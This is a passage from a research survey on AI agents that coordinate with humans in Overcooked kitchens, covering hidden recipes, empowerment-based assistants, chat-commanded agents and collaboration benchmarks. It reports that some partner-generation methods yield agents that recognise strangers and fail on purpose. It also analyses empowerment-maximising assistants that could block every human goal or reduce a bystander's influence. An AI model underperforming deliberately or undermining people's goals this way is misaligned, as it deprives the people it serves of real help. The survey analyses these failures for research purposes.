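The remaining method, Other-Play, relabels the game during training to prevent arbitrary codes. All the layouts tested with it had two recipes, each made of three units of a single ingredient. At the start of an episode, the program randomly set, for each agent, whether the two ingredients were swapped in everything that agent saw. One agent might see an onion where its partner saw broccoli. A rule such as "stand on the left if the order is onions" is then useless, because the players may not mean the same thing by "onions".

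Each cell in the table gives the average self-play score, then the average cross-play score:

| Layout | Self-play agents | State-augmented | Other-Play | FCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
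| Test-Time Wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
| Demo Cook Wide | about 180 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |

(The figure of 180 is the reported gap added to the cross-play score.)

Self-play agents did well with their training partners but lost points with strangers in four of the six layouts. Scores varied widely. In Grounded Coordination Simple, cross-play scores averaged −55 with a standard deviation of 124, so some pairs must have done much better than others.

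The best cross-play score in that layout is FCP's 46, little more than the score for two correct soups. FCP agents also scored poorly there when paired with copies of themselves. The team suggests that one FCP agent may be an unfamiliar partner for another, since each trained only with self-play agents, and that a larger pool of partners might help.

A self-play score of 154 corresponds to nearly eight correct soups. At that pace, the cook that ignores its partner would average about 51 points. So in Grounded Coordination Simple, none of the four methods clearly beat ignoring the partner.

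Demo Cook was the only class in which every method had a positive cross-play score in both layouts. In Demo Cook Simple, state augmentation raised the score from 36 to 112 and cut the reported gap from 138 to 54. More than half of the gap there therefore seems to have come from unfamiliar states, as in the original game, despite the hidden recipe. In Demo Cook Wide, state augmentation barely changed the gap. The team's claim that wide experience of states is not enough holds up well overall, but Demo Cook Simple supports it least.

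### Why a private code fails with a stranger

In recordings of the games, self-play agents put an ingredient on the middle counter as a signal. With an unfamiliar partner, the agents either stopped working or kept delivering the wrong dish.

One pair of agents might use an onion on the counter to mean "make onion soup", while another pair uses it to mean "make broccoli soup". Each code works perfectly for the pair that uses it. Neither has an advantage in the kitchen, so which one a pair learns depends on chance. Pressing the button lowers the score more than using either code, so training on the score discourages the agents from pressing it.

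If the pairs swap cooks, an informed player with an order for broccoli soup puts out an onion, and the new cook makes onion soup. The team loses 20 points. A wrong delivery doesn't change the order, so the informed player puts out another onion and the cook repeats the mistake. A cook that alternated between the soups would have got the second one right. With a reversed code, the team can lose points on every soup, so trained agents can end up with a negative score.

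The assistant updates its belief about the recipe correctly but uses the wrong model of its partner, so each new signal makes it more confident of the wrong recipe.

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) works through the arithmetic in a much smaller game, which inspired the Grounded Coordination layouts. As in the game with the buttons and bulbs, Bob has to guess whether Alice has seen a cat or a dog. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 3 points to show Bob the animal. Either player can also end the game for 1 point.

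A pair scores 10 if both players agree on what the light means and −10 if they use opposite codes. If half the population uses each code, the average score with a random partner is 0. Giving up points to show the animal results in a score of 7 with any partner who guesses what they see, so it is the best policy for strangers, although a pair trained together has no reason to choose it.

Forkel and colleagues address this by giving agents a large bonus for acting randomly during training. They prove that with a large enough bonus, an idealised version of the training always leads to the same policy, wherever it starts. After training, each agent takes the action it rates highest. In the game with a price of 3, agents trained with a suitable bonus learned to show the animal, and separately trained agents worked well together.

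When showing the animal took 8 points from Alice, she would still score 2 if Bob guessed correctly, compared with 1 for ending the game. But she learned to end the game, because the bonus that prevented private codes also made Bob's guesses unreliable, and she could not count on getting the 8 points back. Training of this kind may therefore remove an honest signal that requires giving up points, along with the arbitrary signals.

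Other-Play has a different weakness. It can have several best policies that are incompatible with each other, as Forkel and colleagues note. Swapping the names of the ingredients rules out "stand on the left for onions", but it allows both "put out the ingredient the order needs" and "put out the other ingredient". Either rule works however the program relabels the kitchen, but a player who follows one will mislead a cook who expects the other. In Demo Cook, the soup determines which rule makes sense, at least for ingredients that go in the pot.

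NestRL, from Biswas and colleagues, also avoids private codes by training agents in levels. The scripted cooks at the lowest level use no such codes, and the partners at later levels have stopped learning, so an invented signal would get no useful response and training would not reinforce it. The paper proves that arbitrary signals cannot arise under this training, provided that each agent learns the best possible policy for its partners and that one policy can do well with all of them. The result has not yet been tested in a case where one player needs to tell the other something.

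*OvercookedV2* predicts that off-belief learning, a method it does not test, would do well in Grounded Coordination. In the method's basic form, an agent learns to interpret its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random. The agent then learns nothing about the order from an onion on the counter, but it can still learn about the order from the button's display. The paper predicts that the method would struggle in the Test-Time layouts, where no verifiable signal reveals the recipe in advance.

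### The recipe as the reward parameter

The hidden recipe corresponds closely to θ in an assistance game:

- The possible recipes form the set Θ, and the prior gives them all the same probability.
- The player who can see the indicator stands for the human, who knows θ.
- The other player is the assistant, which knows which recipes are possible and has to choose actions from its own history of observations.
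- Both players receive the same reward, which depends on whether the delivered dish matches θ.

Unlike in the original kitchen, the assistant's belief about θ starts out divided between the recipes, and watching its partner can change which soup it should make. Even an assistant that knew exactly how its partner moves would still need to learn which soup was ordered.

In self-play, a network trained together with the assistant plays the human. The two come close to the optimal pair in the 2016 definition of an assistance game, which allows the players to agree on everything, including a private code, before the human sees θ. The self-play score estimates how well such a pair can do, and the cross-play score shows how badly their agreement can work for someone who was not part of it. A real person would not have trained with the assistant and would probably not signal like any of the ten networks.

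There are also very few possible goals. With two equally likely recipes, the assistant only has to find out which one each order requires. If the game provides feedback, the assistant can do this by delivering a soup and seeing whether it was right. Laidlaw and colleagues' building game has far too many possible houses for the assistant to find the right one by trial and error.

An assistance game also draws θ once and keeps it for the whole episode. An assistant that cooks for the same person for a week may notice that she never wants onions and stop offering them. In the OvercookedV2 experiments, θ changes after every successful delivery and the new recipe does not depend on the old ones, so a long run of broccoli orders does not help predict the next order. The assistant can still learn from earlier orders how its partner signals or cooks, which is again knowledge of k.

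The recipe is also an order posted by the environment, which the informed player only relays. If the assistant could see the indicator, it would need no information from its partner, and if the partner misread the recipe, the indicator would still be correct. By contrast, no indicator could correct a person about which soup she would like. The closest equivalent to pressing the button would be asking her, but her answer is another human action, which the assistant has to interpret using some model of how she talks and what she leaves unsaid.

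OvercookedV2 is harder than an ordinary assistance game in one respect, because the assistant may not see its partner pick up the onion. In the standard definition of an assistance game, both players see the whole state and each other's actions.

That last difficulty also occurs without a posted order. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses a ring-shaped kitchen with onions and tomatoes, where the cooks lose sight of each other when they are on opposite sides. The three recipes are one onion with one tomato, one onion with two tomatoes, and two onions with one tomato. The agent has to use the contents of the pot and the dispenser its partner visits to infer which recipe the partner is making.

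Even an agent that can see the pot clearly may not be able to tell which dish its partner has chosen to make, since one onion and one tomato fit all three recipes. In OvercookedV2, by contrast, the order determines which dish will score, whatever either player has started cooking.

### What newer methods have achieved

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* introduced a method called MATE and tested it on Demo Cook Simple. Each MATE agent has an attention map, which records how much weight its network gives to each part of what it sees. At every timestep, the agent receives its partner's map from the previous timestep. An additional training objective encourages the agent to attend to the objects its partner is about to attend to. MATE builds on Other-Play, so the agents also train with relabelled ingredients.

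Each agent received only the part of its partner's map that fell within its own view, so that it could not cheat by reading the indicator from that map. The two views overlapped for about 262 of the 400 timesteps, and then by only 11 cells on average. In one recorded game, the informed agent returns to the pot with the ingredient the new order needs. The other agent attends to that ingredient, which reveals the recipe and shows that the soup already in the pot is the right one to deliver.

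MATE averaged 132 points in cross-play, compared with 125 for agents trained with a high bonus for randomness, 117 for Other-Play and 104 for ordinary PPO. MATE scored 143 in self-play, so changing partners lowered its score only a little. Its advantage over the other methods is less certain, because each average comes from only twelve training runs. The standard errors are about 3 points for MATE, 14 for the high-bonus agents and 11 for Other-Play, and MATE's leads over these two methods are small given these errors.

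The rise in Other-Play's score, from 47 in 2025 to 117, may be the more informative result. The MATE researchers attribute it to a change in the network's input. The 2025 agents received a grid of the whole kitchen with everything out of sight left blank, so they could tie their habits to fixed places on the map. The newer agents received a view centred on themselves. If the explanation is right, much of Other-Play's trouble in this layout came from conventions about places, which swapping the ingredients did not prevent. It also means that the two papers' scores are not directly comparable.

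Networks that learn from a long record of play have done much worse. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) used OvercookedV2 to test transformers, the type of network behind large language models. These agents are supposed to adapt during a game by reading the history of their observations, actions and rewards, without changing their weights.

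One method, Algorithm Distillation, trains the network on records of other agents improving from beginner to expert, in the hope that it will learn to improve in the same way. The other, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, learns to predict what an expert would do with the partner shown in the history. Each partner kept the same policy throughout, so the agents did not face partners that adapted to them.

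Both methods often scored below simple random baselines with new partners, and they did not clearly improve over long periods of play. The penalty for wrong dishes may partly explain the low scores, since an agent that can cook but misjudges the recipe loses 20 points each time, while an agent that wanders about without delivering anything loses no points.

In the benchmark, agents trained with partners produced by reinforcement learning but were tested with scripted ones. Some of the failure may come from this demanding change rather than from an inability to infer anything about a partner. Jing and colleagues also tried different lengths of history and let the agents see their partner's actions, and concluded that the settings alone did not explain the problem. Their agents could see past rewards, which an assistance game would not allow, so they failed at what should have been an easier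 task.

Another approach is to train an agent with partners whose codes conflict. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani, 2025) builds on methods that reward each new partner for doing well with its own copy and badly with the partners already in the pool. Such partners may learn to recognise an unfamiliar player and fail on purpose, which makes them poor training partners. To prevent this, the program also starts some self-play games from positions that mismatched pairs had reached, so every partner has to learn to play as well as it can from those positions. Much of this training happens in a learned simulation of the kitchen, which reduces the number of real games needed.

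Loo and colleagues tried the method in the original game and in partially observable kitchens from OvercookedV2, and tested the resulting agents with unfamiliar programs and with people. A pool of this kind is attractive for hidden recipes because an agent that has met several conflicting codes has a reason to check which one its partner is using.

### Tests with people

*OvercookedV2* includes an interface that lets people play, and it names tests between people and AI agents as future work. The MATE experiments used only AI partners, and the paper leaves open whether its attention signal would be useful with a person. A human player has no attention map to share, so the agent would need a substitute, perhaps eye-tracking data.

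Some newer studies with people returned to the original kitchens, where both players can see everything. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained agents with partners that avoid certain states of the game, and included real people in their evaluation. Their Overcooked experiments used the five layouts from 2019.

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people each played one game with each of six types of agent, on either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. After every game, they rated statements about whether the agent adapted to them, acted consistently, seemed human-like, got in their way or was frustrating. The person and the agent shared a task and nobody had a private order, so there was no reason to ask whether the agent had understood what the person wanted.

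## An assistant trained without the reward: empowerment in Overcooked

The original kitchen has no private orders, but researchers can still hide its one recipe from an assistant by never training it on the game's reward. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues trained an assistant that neither received the reward nor tried to estimate it. The assistant learned to act so that the human's actions had more effect on what happened next.

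An assistant that infers a person's goal needs a set of goals to choose from, and inference is hard when there are many possible goals or when nobody can list them. To avoid this problem, *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) had proposed increasing the person's control over their surroundings instead. For example, a cook who can reach every shelf is better placed to make any dish.

### Measuring a person's influence

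Empowerment measures how strongly an agent's actions affect the future. Suppose a cook steps left or right with equal probability, and each step leads to a different part of the kitchen. Anyone who sees where the cook ends up can tell which way they stepped, so the action carries one bit of influence. If an assistant blocks the way and the cook ends up in the same place regardless, the influence is zero. The assistant can restore it by moving aside, without knowing what the cook was going to fetch.

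Myers and colleagues measure this with mutual information, the average amount that one quantity reveals about another:

I(aᴴ; s⁺ | s) = E[ log( P(s⁺ | s, aᴴ) / P(s⁺ | s) ) ].

Here s is the current state, aᴴ is the human's action, and s⁺ is a later state of the kitchen. The program picks s⁺ at random from the future, with nearer timesteps more likely. If γ is 0.9, s⁺ lies about ten timesteps ahead on average. The assistant's objective is the discounted sum of this influence over the whole game:

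E(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ I(aₜᴴ; s⁺ | sₜ) ].

Because of the sum, the assistant has a reason to do things now that give the human more influence later. When the researchers had it optimize only for the next step, it did far worse in their gridworld test.

Earlier work usually defined empowerment as the most influence an agent could have if it chose its actions to maximize that influence. Myers and colleagues instead use the influence the human has through their actual behavior, and call this effective empowerment. For example, a row of light switches that nobody touches would add to the older measure but not to effective empowerment.

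### From recorded games to a training signal

The kitchen has too many possible states to calculate these probabilities directly, so the method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), uses neural networks to estimate their ratio. A successor representation summarises which states tend to follow the current one.

1. The assistant plays with a simulated human, and the program stores the states and both players' actions.
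2. The program draws a batch of moments from these games, each paired with a state that came later in the same game.
3. Three networks turn this material into lists of numbers. The first, φ(s, aᴿ, aᴴ), encodes the current state and both players' actions. The second, φ′(s, aᴿ), leaves out the human's action. The third, ψ(s⁺), encodes the later state.
4. Training is contrastive, which means that the networks learn to match each moment with its own future and not with the other futures in the batch. The score for a match is the inner product of the two lists.
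5. After enough training, φ·ψ approximates the logarithm of how much likelier s⁺ is than usual, given the state and both actions. The product φ′·ψ does the same without the human's action.
6. Subtracting one from the other leaves an estimate of what the human's action added. This is the assistant's reward: r = (φ − φ′)·ψ.

For example, suppose a given state and assistant's move lead to a full pot 6 per cent of the time, but 24 per cent of the time if the human also drops an onion. If the human drops an onion and the pot fills, the assistant's reward is log 4, or about 1.4. If the human's action didn't change the chance of a full pot, the reward would be zero.

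A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the assistant on this reward. The program keeps updating the networks during training, because changing the assistant's behaviour also changes what the human's actions lead to.

### Results in the gridworld and the kitchen

The researchers first used a benchmark from Du and colleagues, in which a simulated human walks to a goal square and the assistant can move obstacles one step at a time. With two obstacles, ESR and the older method, AvE, eventually earned similar rewards, though ESR learned more slowly. With more obstacles, up to ten, ESR clearly outperformed AvE, which did worse than an assistant acting at random. AvE estimates empowerment by simulating random futures and measuring how much their final states vary, which is harder in complex environments. Two comparison methods that tried to infer the human's goal or reward also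 failed on all but the easiest version.

In Overcooked, the human was a network that imitates recorded human play. ESR's competitors were AvE, a random assistant, and a "reward inference" method that estimates the reward from behaviour and then pursues it. These were the average scores:

| Layout | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
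| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR had the highest average in every layout. But at 20 points per soup, its lead over the random assistant was about one soup per game in Cramped Room, two-thirds of a soup in Asymmetric Advantages, and one soup every eight games in Coordination Ring. The Coordination Ring results come from five training runs, compared with 15 for Cramped Room.

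The random assistant's 69 points in Cramped Room suggest that the simulated human did much of the cooking. An assistant could beat that score partly by staying out of the way, which would also increase the human's influence. The table doesn't include an assistant that stands in a corner, so it can't show how much of ESR's lead came from active help. It also doesn't include an assistant trained on the game reward, which would have shown how many points the assistant lost by not knowing that reward.

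One recorded game in Coordination Ring provides some evidence that the ESR assistant actively helps. It waits for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then adds another. It follows the human even though a second pot is nearly full, and an assistant trained on the score would have good reason to finish that one first.

### What the assistant did not know

The ESR assistant received no points for soups and no bonuses for useful steps. It had no recipe or list of possible goals, and it did not assume that the human was pursuing a reward. It could see the whole kitchen, and its training used the human's actions and the states that followed them.

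Those actions revealed a lot about the recipe, since the simulated human imitated people who had been making onion soup. The assistant also trained by trial and error with the human policy it was supposed to help, so it had plenty of time to learn that partner's habits. Myers and colleagues did not test the assistant with real people.

The experiment uses the unchanged kitchen to test whether an assistant can become useful without learning from the score. But every game it learned from had the same goal, so a fixed routine of bringing onions to the human's pot would work in all of them. A good score therefore does not show that the assistant could tell whether the human wanted onion soup or tomato soup.

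It would also have had difficulty doing so because its policy has no memory of the human's earlier actions. It could respond only to visible signs of what the human wanted, such as a tomato in their hand or in the pot.

### When more influence guarantees more reward

Myers and colleagues prove a link between influence and reward under four conditions:

- The human is more likely to take actions that lead to more reward. A number β sets how strong this tendency is, as in Bayesian Delegation.
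- The possible rewards are spread evenly over all the states of the world, so no state is a more likely goal than another.
- Every state remains reachable from the starting state.
- The assistant looks far enough ahead, with γ close to 1.

The result is √E ≤ (β/e) J, where E is effective empowerment, J is the human's average reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and e is about 2.72. If β is 5 and E is 1, the human's average reward must be at least 0.54. More empowerment raises this minimum, although the actual reward may already be well above it.

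The theorem averages over all the rewards the human might have, so it guarantees nothing about a particular person's dish. The original kitchen also violates the second condition, because it has only one goal. The proof bounds empowerment by how much the human's actions reveal about their reward. When only one reward is possible, the actions can't reveal anything about it, so the theorem guarantees only that J is at least zero and doesn't explain why ESR did well in Overcooked.

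### When influence and reward come apart

Pursuing one goal often means giving up the ability to pursue others, and an assistant that values influence may resist that. Myers and colleagues themselves give the example of a family that has fewer choices of holiday destination after having a child. An assistant should not try to prevent them from having children for that reason.

The problem also appears in an invented example with two soups. A human picks up an onion or a tomato, and one of three assistants makes a soup, which earns 20 points if it is the one the human wants. In the first case, the human is equally likely to want either soup and always picks up the right ingredient. In the second, the human always wants onion soup but picks up a tomato by mistake one time in ten.

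| What the assistant makes | Influence, either soup wanted | Average points | Influence, only onion wanted | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The soup that matches the pick | 1 bit | 20 | 0.47 bits | 18 |
| The other soup | 1 bit | 0 | 0.47 bits | 2 |
| Always onion soup | 0 bits | 10 | 0 bits | 20 |

In both cases, an assistant that always makes the wrong soup gives the human as much influence as one that follows the pick. In the second case, the assistant that always makes onion soup gives the human no influence, yet it earns the most points because it ignores the human's mistakes. If the human never made mistakes there, all three assistants would give the human no influence, and the method would have nothing to learn from. ESR presumably worked in Overcooked because the simulated human's actions varied.

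The real kitchen offers some protection against the reversed assistant, since an onion stays an onion once the human has put it in the pot. An assistant that controls what a person's commands do could reverse the results more easily.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant that maximises empowerment can make every human goal unattainable. In the paper's example, the human has four possible goals and three timesteps. One assistant blocks all four goals but lets the human flip seven unrelated switches. The human then has eight options at each timestep, including doing nothing, which gives 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment. The other assistant freezes the switches and lets the human reach any goal. This allows only 13 outcomes (one of four goals reached at one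 of three times, or none), so empowerment is log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues apply this result to the work of Myers and colleagues wherever the human can control more features of the world than they have goals. But the example measures the most influence the human could have, while effective empowerment measures the influence they actually have. A person who pursues only the goals and never touches the switches has no influence with the first assistant and 2 bits with the second, so effective empowerment correctly favours the second. It could still favour the first if the person often flipped switches idly.

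Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose measuring something closer to success. Their measure uses the probability that the person would reach each goal on a list if they tried, and it doesn't require a belief about which goal the person has. Whichever soup the person wants, this would rank the three assistants in the same order as their points. Unlike ESR, the measure requires someone to supply the list of goals and a model of how the person would pursue each one.

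Increasing one person's influence can also reduce another's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander to gridworlds with movable boxes. Compared with a random assistant, one that maximised its user's empowerment reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 56 per cent of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. An assistant that inferred the user's goal reduced it in 49 to 96 per cent, with the highest figure occurring when the assistant could freeze the bystander. Maximising the user's empowerment was therefore often less harmful, but neither objective gave the assistant a reason to protect the bystander.

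### An extension to coding

Several of the same researchers later tried the idea with real people. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to suggest code. They reasoned that programmers have little influence over the final program while typing predictable code, so the assistant should write that part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

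The method takes existing programs and uses a language model to estimate how predictable each continuation is. It then trains the assistant on the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold. The language model is given the code so far but not the problem the program is meant to solve. The mathematical link to effective empowerment is loose, because the method uses a rough estimate of an upper bound on it.

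In a study with 18 programmers, 78 per cent said they preferred this assistant to an untrained model limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion. They accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the other model's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. It also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333. These results show that people liked an assistant that stopped when it could not confidently predict what they would write next. It left the choice to them, so it did not have to work out which program they wanted.

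## Wishes given in words, settings or player profiles

An assistant that can only watch a person must infer what they are doing and why. Since 2023, researchers have built kitchens where the person can tell the assistant through a chat window or a settings menu. What the assistant learns from a message depends on what it already knows. If it didn't know which soup the person wanted, "Make tomato soup" gives it the reward parameter θ. If both players can already read the orders, the same message mostly settles who does what.

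### Commands in a kitchen with visible orders

*LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) adds chat to a busier version of the game. Players chop onions, tomatoes and lettuce and combine them into four soups, called Alice, Bob, Cathy and David. Three orders are open at any time, or four on the fastest map, and each lasts 60 or 70 seconds. A soup delivered on time earns 15 or 20 points, an expired order deducts 5, and a soup left too long in the pot starts a fire.

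The person can speak to the agent during play or pause the game and type. A large language model can take seconds to respond, which is too slow in a game where players act two or three times a second. The Hierarchical Language Agent therefore has three parts:

1. The "Slow Mind", which runs on GPT-3.5, turns the person's message into a concrete request. It then checks from time to time whether the agent has fulfilled the request, and writes replies.
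2. The "Fast Mind", a smaller Llama 2 model, picks the next task from a list of 21, such as chopping lettuce or serving Bob Soup. It works from the raw message until the Slow Mind has interpreted it.
3. The "Executor", an ordinary script, converts the task into moves.

The Fast Mind chooses the task with the highest value of U, where

log U(a | s) ∝ log P(a | s) + α V(a | s).

P is the probability that the language model gives to task a, and V is a value that the researchers set by hand according to how much the task helps the score. Cooking a soup has a V of 0.54 if an unfinished order needs it, and 0 otherwise. The weight α is smaller while a request is outstanding and larger once the agent has fulfilled it. So the agent always has information about what the game rewards, but a message temporarily reduces the weight of that information.

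The commands that Liu and colleagues published are mostly about dividing the work, such as "Chop 3 Lettuce", "Help me with the third soup on the orders please" and "Focus on the orders". The speaker wants a particular job done, and the reason is already clear from the order list.

In one of their tests, however, 26 of the 30 commands were for an ingredient or soup that no current order needed. The command "Bob Soup is about to timeout!", for example, came when there was no order for Bob Soup. The commands fell into three groups: exact quantities, hints, and references to something said earlier ("One more please"). A command counted as passed only if the agent carried it out within 60 seconds in at least three of five attempts, so an agent that looked only at the orders would have failed.

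The full agent passed all the quantity commands, 90 per cent of the hints and 70 per cent of the references. With only the small model, it passed 60 per cent of the quantity commands, 60 per cent of the hints and 30 per cent of the references.

This test separates the person's request from the game score, which was largely not true of the kitchens where the agent had to infer hidden tastes from play. But the request is hidden only until the person speaks, and the agent's prompt includes the instruction to "follow the human's intention even if it is not on the orders", so the agent only has to interpret the words. It found no request in "Why are we always short of tomatoes?" When the person asked for David Soup and then for help "with that again", it settled on one Bob Soup and one Alice Soup.

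The study with people went back to the game score. Each of 60 volunteers played on one of four maps, with instructions to score as highly as possible. These were the average scores:

| Agent | Ring | Partition | Bottleneck | Quick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model only | 80.9 | 33.0 | 102.4 | 60.8 |
| Small model only | 92.5 | 57.7 | 103.8 | 71.2 |
| Full agent | 114.4 | 100.3 | 130.3 | 117.2 |

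The full agent averaged about 42 per cent more than the better of the other two, and the volunteers clearly preferred it. It is harder to tell how much their messages contributed, because all three agents accepted commands and the full agent was also by far the fastest. In the latency test it chose a task about one second after a command, while the large model alone took about four. The paper illustrates one game in which the volunteer sent no messages. The study didn't test the full agent with the chat switched off, which would have shown how much the messages helped.

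### Choosing how the helper behaves

A settings menu leaves the AI less to interpret than a sentence does. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) let people set how much their AI partner should do certain jobs. They used the five layouts from 2019 and the usual three-onion soup, which earned both players 1 point.

Their method, Behavior Shaping, trains one network that receives a set of weights along with its view of the kitchen. There are three weights, for delivering a dish, putting an onion in a pot and plating a soup. The agent's reward at each timestep is

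rᵢ = R(s, a) + Σₖ ωₖ nₖ,

where R is the shared reward for deliveries, nₖ is 1 if agent i has just done job k and 0 otherwise, and ωₖ is the weight for that job. The program draws new weights at random for each training game. The network therefore learns many ways of playing, and a person can later choose among them. The menu offers "Discourage" (−1), "Neutral" (0) and "Encourage" (1).

In the second experiment, a single control covered both plating and delivering. On "Encourage", an agent that plates and delivers a soup earns 3 points under the formula, 1 from the shared reward and 2 from the weights. On "Discourage", it earns −1. If the human does both jobs, the agent earns 1 on any setting. A discouraged agent therefore does best by leaving the soup to the human, and it has no reason to step in even if the human never serves it. The setting can lower the team's score even though the team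 is scored the same way as before.

The first experiment tested whether this training produced a good partner. The researchers set every weight to zero and showed the 59 participants no controls. Participants played 45-second rounds with the Behavior Shaping agent and with an ordinary self-play agent, and said which they preferred. Teams with the Behavior Shaping agent delivered more dishes on four of the five layouts, and people preferred it on the same four.

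The exception was Forced Coordination, where the player on one side does all three jobs, so changing the weights doesn't vary the other player's work. McDonald and Gonzalez add that the player who only passes supplies may have learned less, because its partner sometimes had little reason to use those supplies.

The second experiment had 116 participants, who earned a bonus for every dish. On each of two layouts, they played three rounds with a partner they could control, three with one whose settings they could see but not change, and three with one whose settings were hidden. After every round they rated the partner on a scale with 21 steps. The table shows how much higher the ratings were than for the partner with hidden settings, after adjusting for the score, the layout and the settings themselves:

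| Partner | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings visible but fixed | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Settings chosen by the participant | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |

Participants found the partner more predictable when they could see its settings, but they found it more effective and enjoyable only when they had chosen the settings themselves. An extra dish raised the enjoyment rating by 1.23, slightly less than choosing the settings did. Ratings also rose when the partner seemed to follow its settings, and the effectiveness and enjoyment ratings rose more if the participant had chosen those settings.

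For a tenth round, participants could choose which partner to play with, and most chose the one they could control. On three layouts they tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although other settings scored as well or better on average. McDonald and Gonzalez see this as a sign that people value predictability. After three rounds with the controls, many participants may also not have known which settings scored best, or they may have wanted to keep one of the jobs for themselves.

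A wish about the helper's conduct could be part of θ in an assistance game, because the reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) depends on the assistant's actions as well as the human's. Someone who enjoys serving soup may be worse off if the assistant serves it. But in this experiment the agent got the setting from the menu before the round began, so it had nothing to infer. Where settings were hidden, the human had to guess the agent's settings.

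### When one agent has to explain the recipe

*Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives two language-model agents more to talk about by showing the recipe to only one of them. The agents work in separate areas and exchange items over a counter. One has the ingredients, dishes, chopping board and blender, and the other has the pot, the oven and the place to deliver the food, so neither can finish a dish alone.

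The 30 tasks fall into six levels by how many collaborative actions they need. The agents talk in ordinary language, but a request for help must also name the exact actions, such as picking up an apple from the dispenser and putting it on the counter. The agent receiving the request can carry out these steps without understanding the whole recipe.

The agents succeed if they deliver the right dish within one and a half times the shortest possible time. Sun and colleagues also compare each agent's actions with sequences that the team wrote out in advance as correct ways of doing its part:

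TES = max (1 + β²) D / (m + β² n).

TES stands for trajectory efficiency score. Here m is the number of actions in a correct sequence, n is the number the agent took, and D is the number of the agent's actions that match that sequence in the right order. The maximum runs over all correct sequences, and β is 0.95. An agent that completes an eight-action sequence but adds two unnecessary actions scores about 0.89. A request counts as correct if the requested actions would raise the score of the agent that has to perform them.

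GPT-4o, the strongest model on the easier tasks, succeeded in 94 per cent of games at the first level, 68 per cent at the third, 2 per cent at the fifth and 4 per cent at the sixth. Ten human participants did almost perfectly at every level. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to what current models can do.

The pattern of mistakes may be more lasting. Most models with at least 14 billion parameters were better at responding to requests than at making them. They usually got the first collaborative action right and did worse on later ones. When Sun and colleagues moved a later action to the start of the task, the models handled it much better, so the main difficulty was keeping track of their place in the recipe rather than the action itself.

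In this kitchen, one agent doesn't know how to make the dish. The other agent only relays the instructions from the game, like the player who sees the recipe indicator in OvercookedV2.

### Partners defined by a personality

*CollabBench* (2026) has a shared goal but hides the partner's character. It adds a "send message" action to Overcooked-AI and pairs the agent under test with simulated players, 15 for each of five layouts. The language model DeepSeek-V3.1 plays each one from a written profile.

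The researchers based the profiles on the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions in psychology. They prompted several language models to play with low, medium or high levels of each trait, grouped similar stretches of play, and had a model summarise the thinking and behaviour in each group. Another model checked whether players given a profile reasoned and acted consistently with it, and experts reviewed the profiles that passed. One simulated player is anxious, hesitates a lot and keeps sending messages.

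In the earlier belief formula, a profile is part of k, the partner's type, and θ is the same for everyone. The partner reveals its profile through its messages and behaviour. The benchmark counts game points, and a language model grades the agent's helpfulness, trustfulness and empathy. An agent that orders an anxious partner about can therefore do badly even if the soup arrives on time.

One version of GPT-5.2 received its partner's profile and the grading principles in advance. In the first player's position, its helpfulness grade was 2.68, compared with 1.63 for the ordinary version. Its empathy grade was 3.47, compared with 2.27, and its game score was 143, compared with 135. In the second player's position, the grades also rose, but the game score fell from 137 to 135. The extra information greatly improved the grades but made little difference to the game score. The comparison can't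 separate the effects of the profile and the principles, because the agent received both.

The team also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with one reward for the game score and another for the quality of each step. The second reward included credit for sending messages and a grade from a language model. In the kitchen, the trained model's score rose from 87 to 99 in the first position and from 86 to 102 in the second. Its grades rose too, but helpfulness in the second position rose only from 0.53 to 0.55.

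These gains come from the five kitchen layouts the model had trained on. DeepSeek-V3.1 both played the partners and gave the final grades, so the grades partly measure how well the agent meets one language model's standard for a good teammate.

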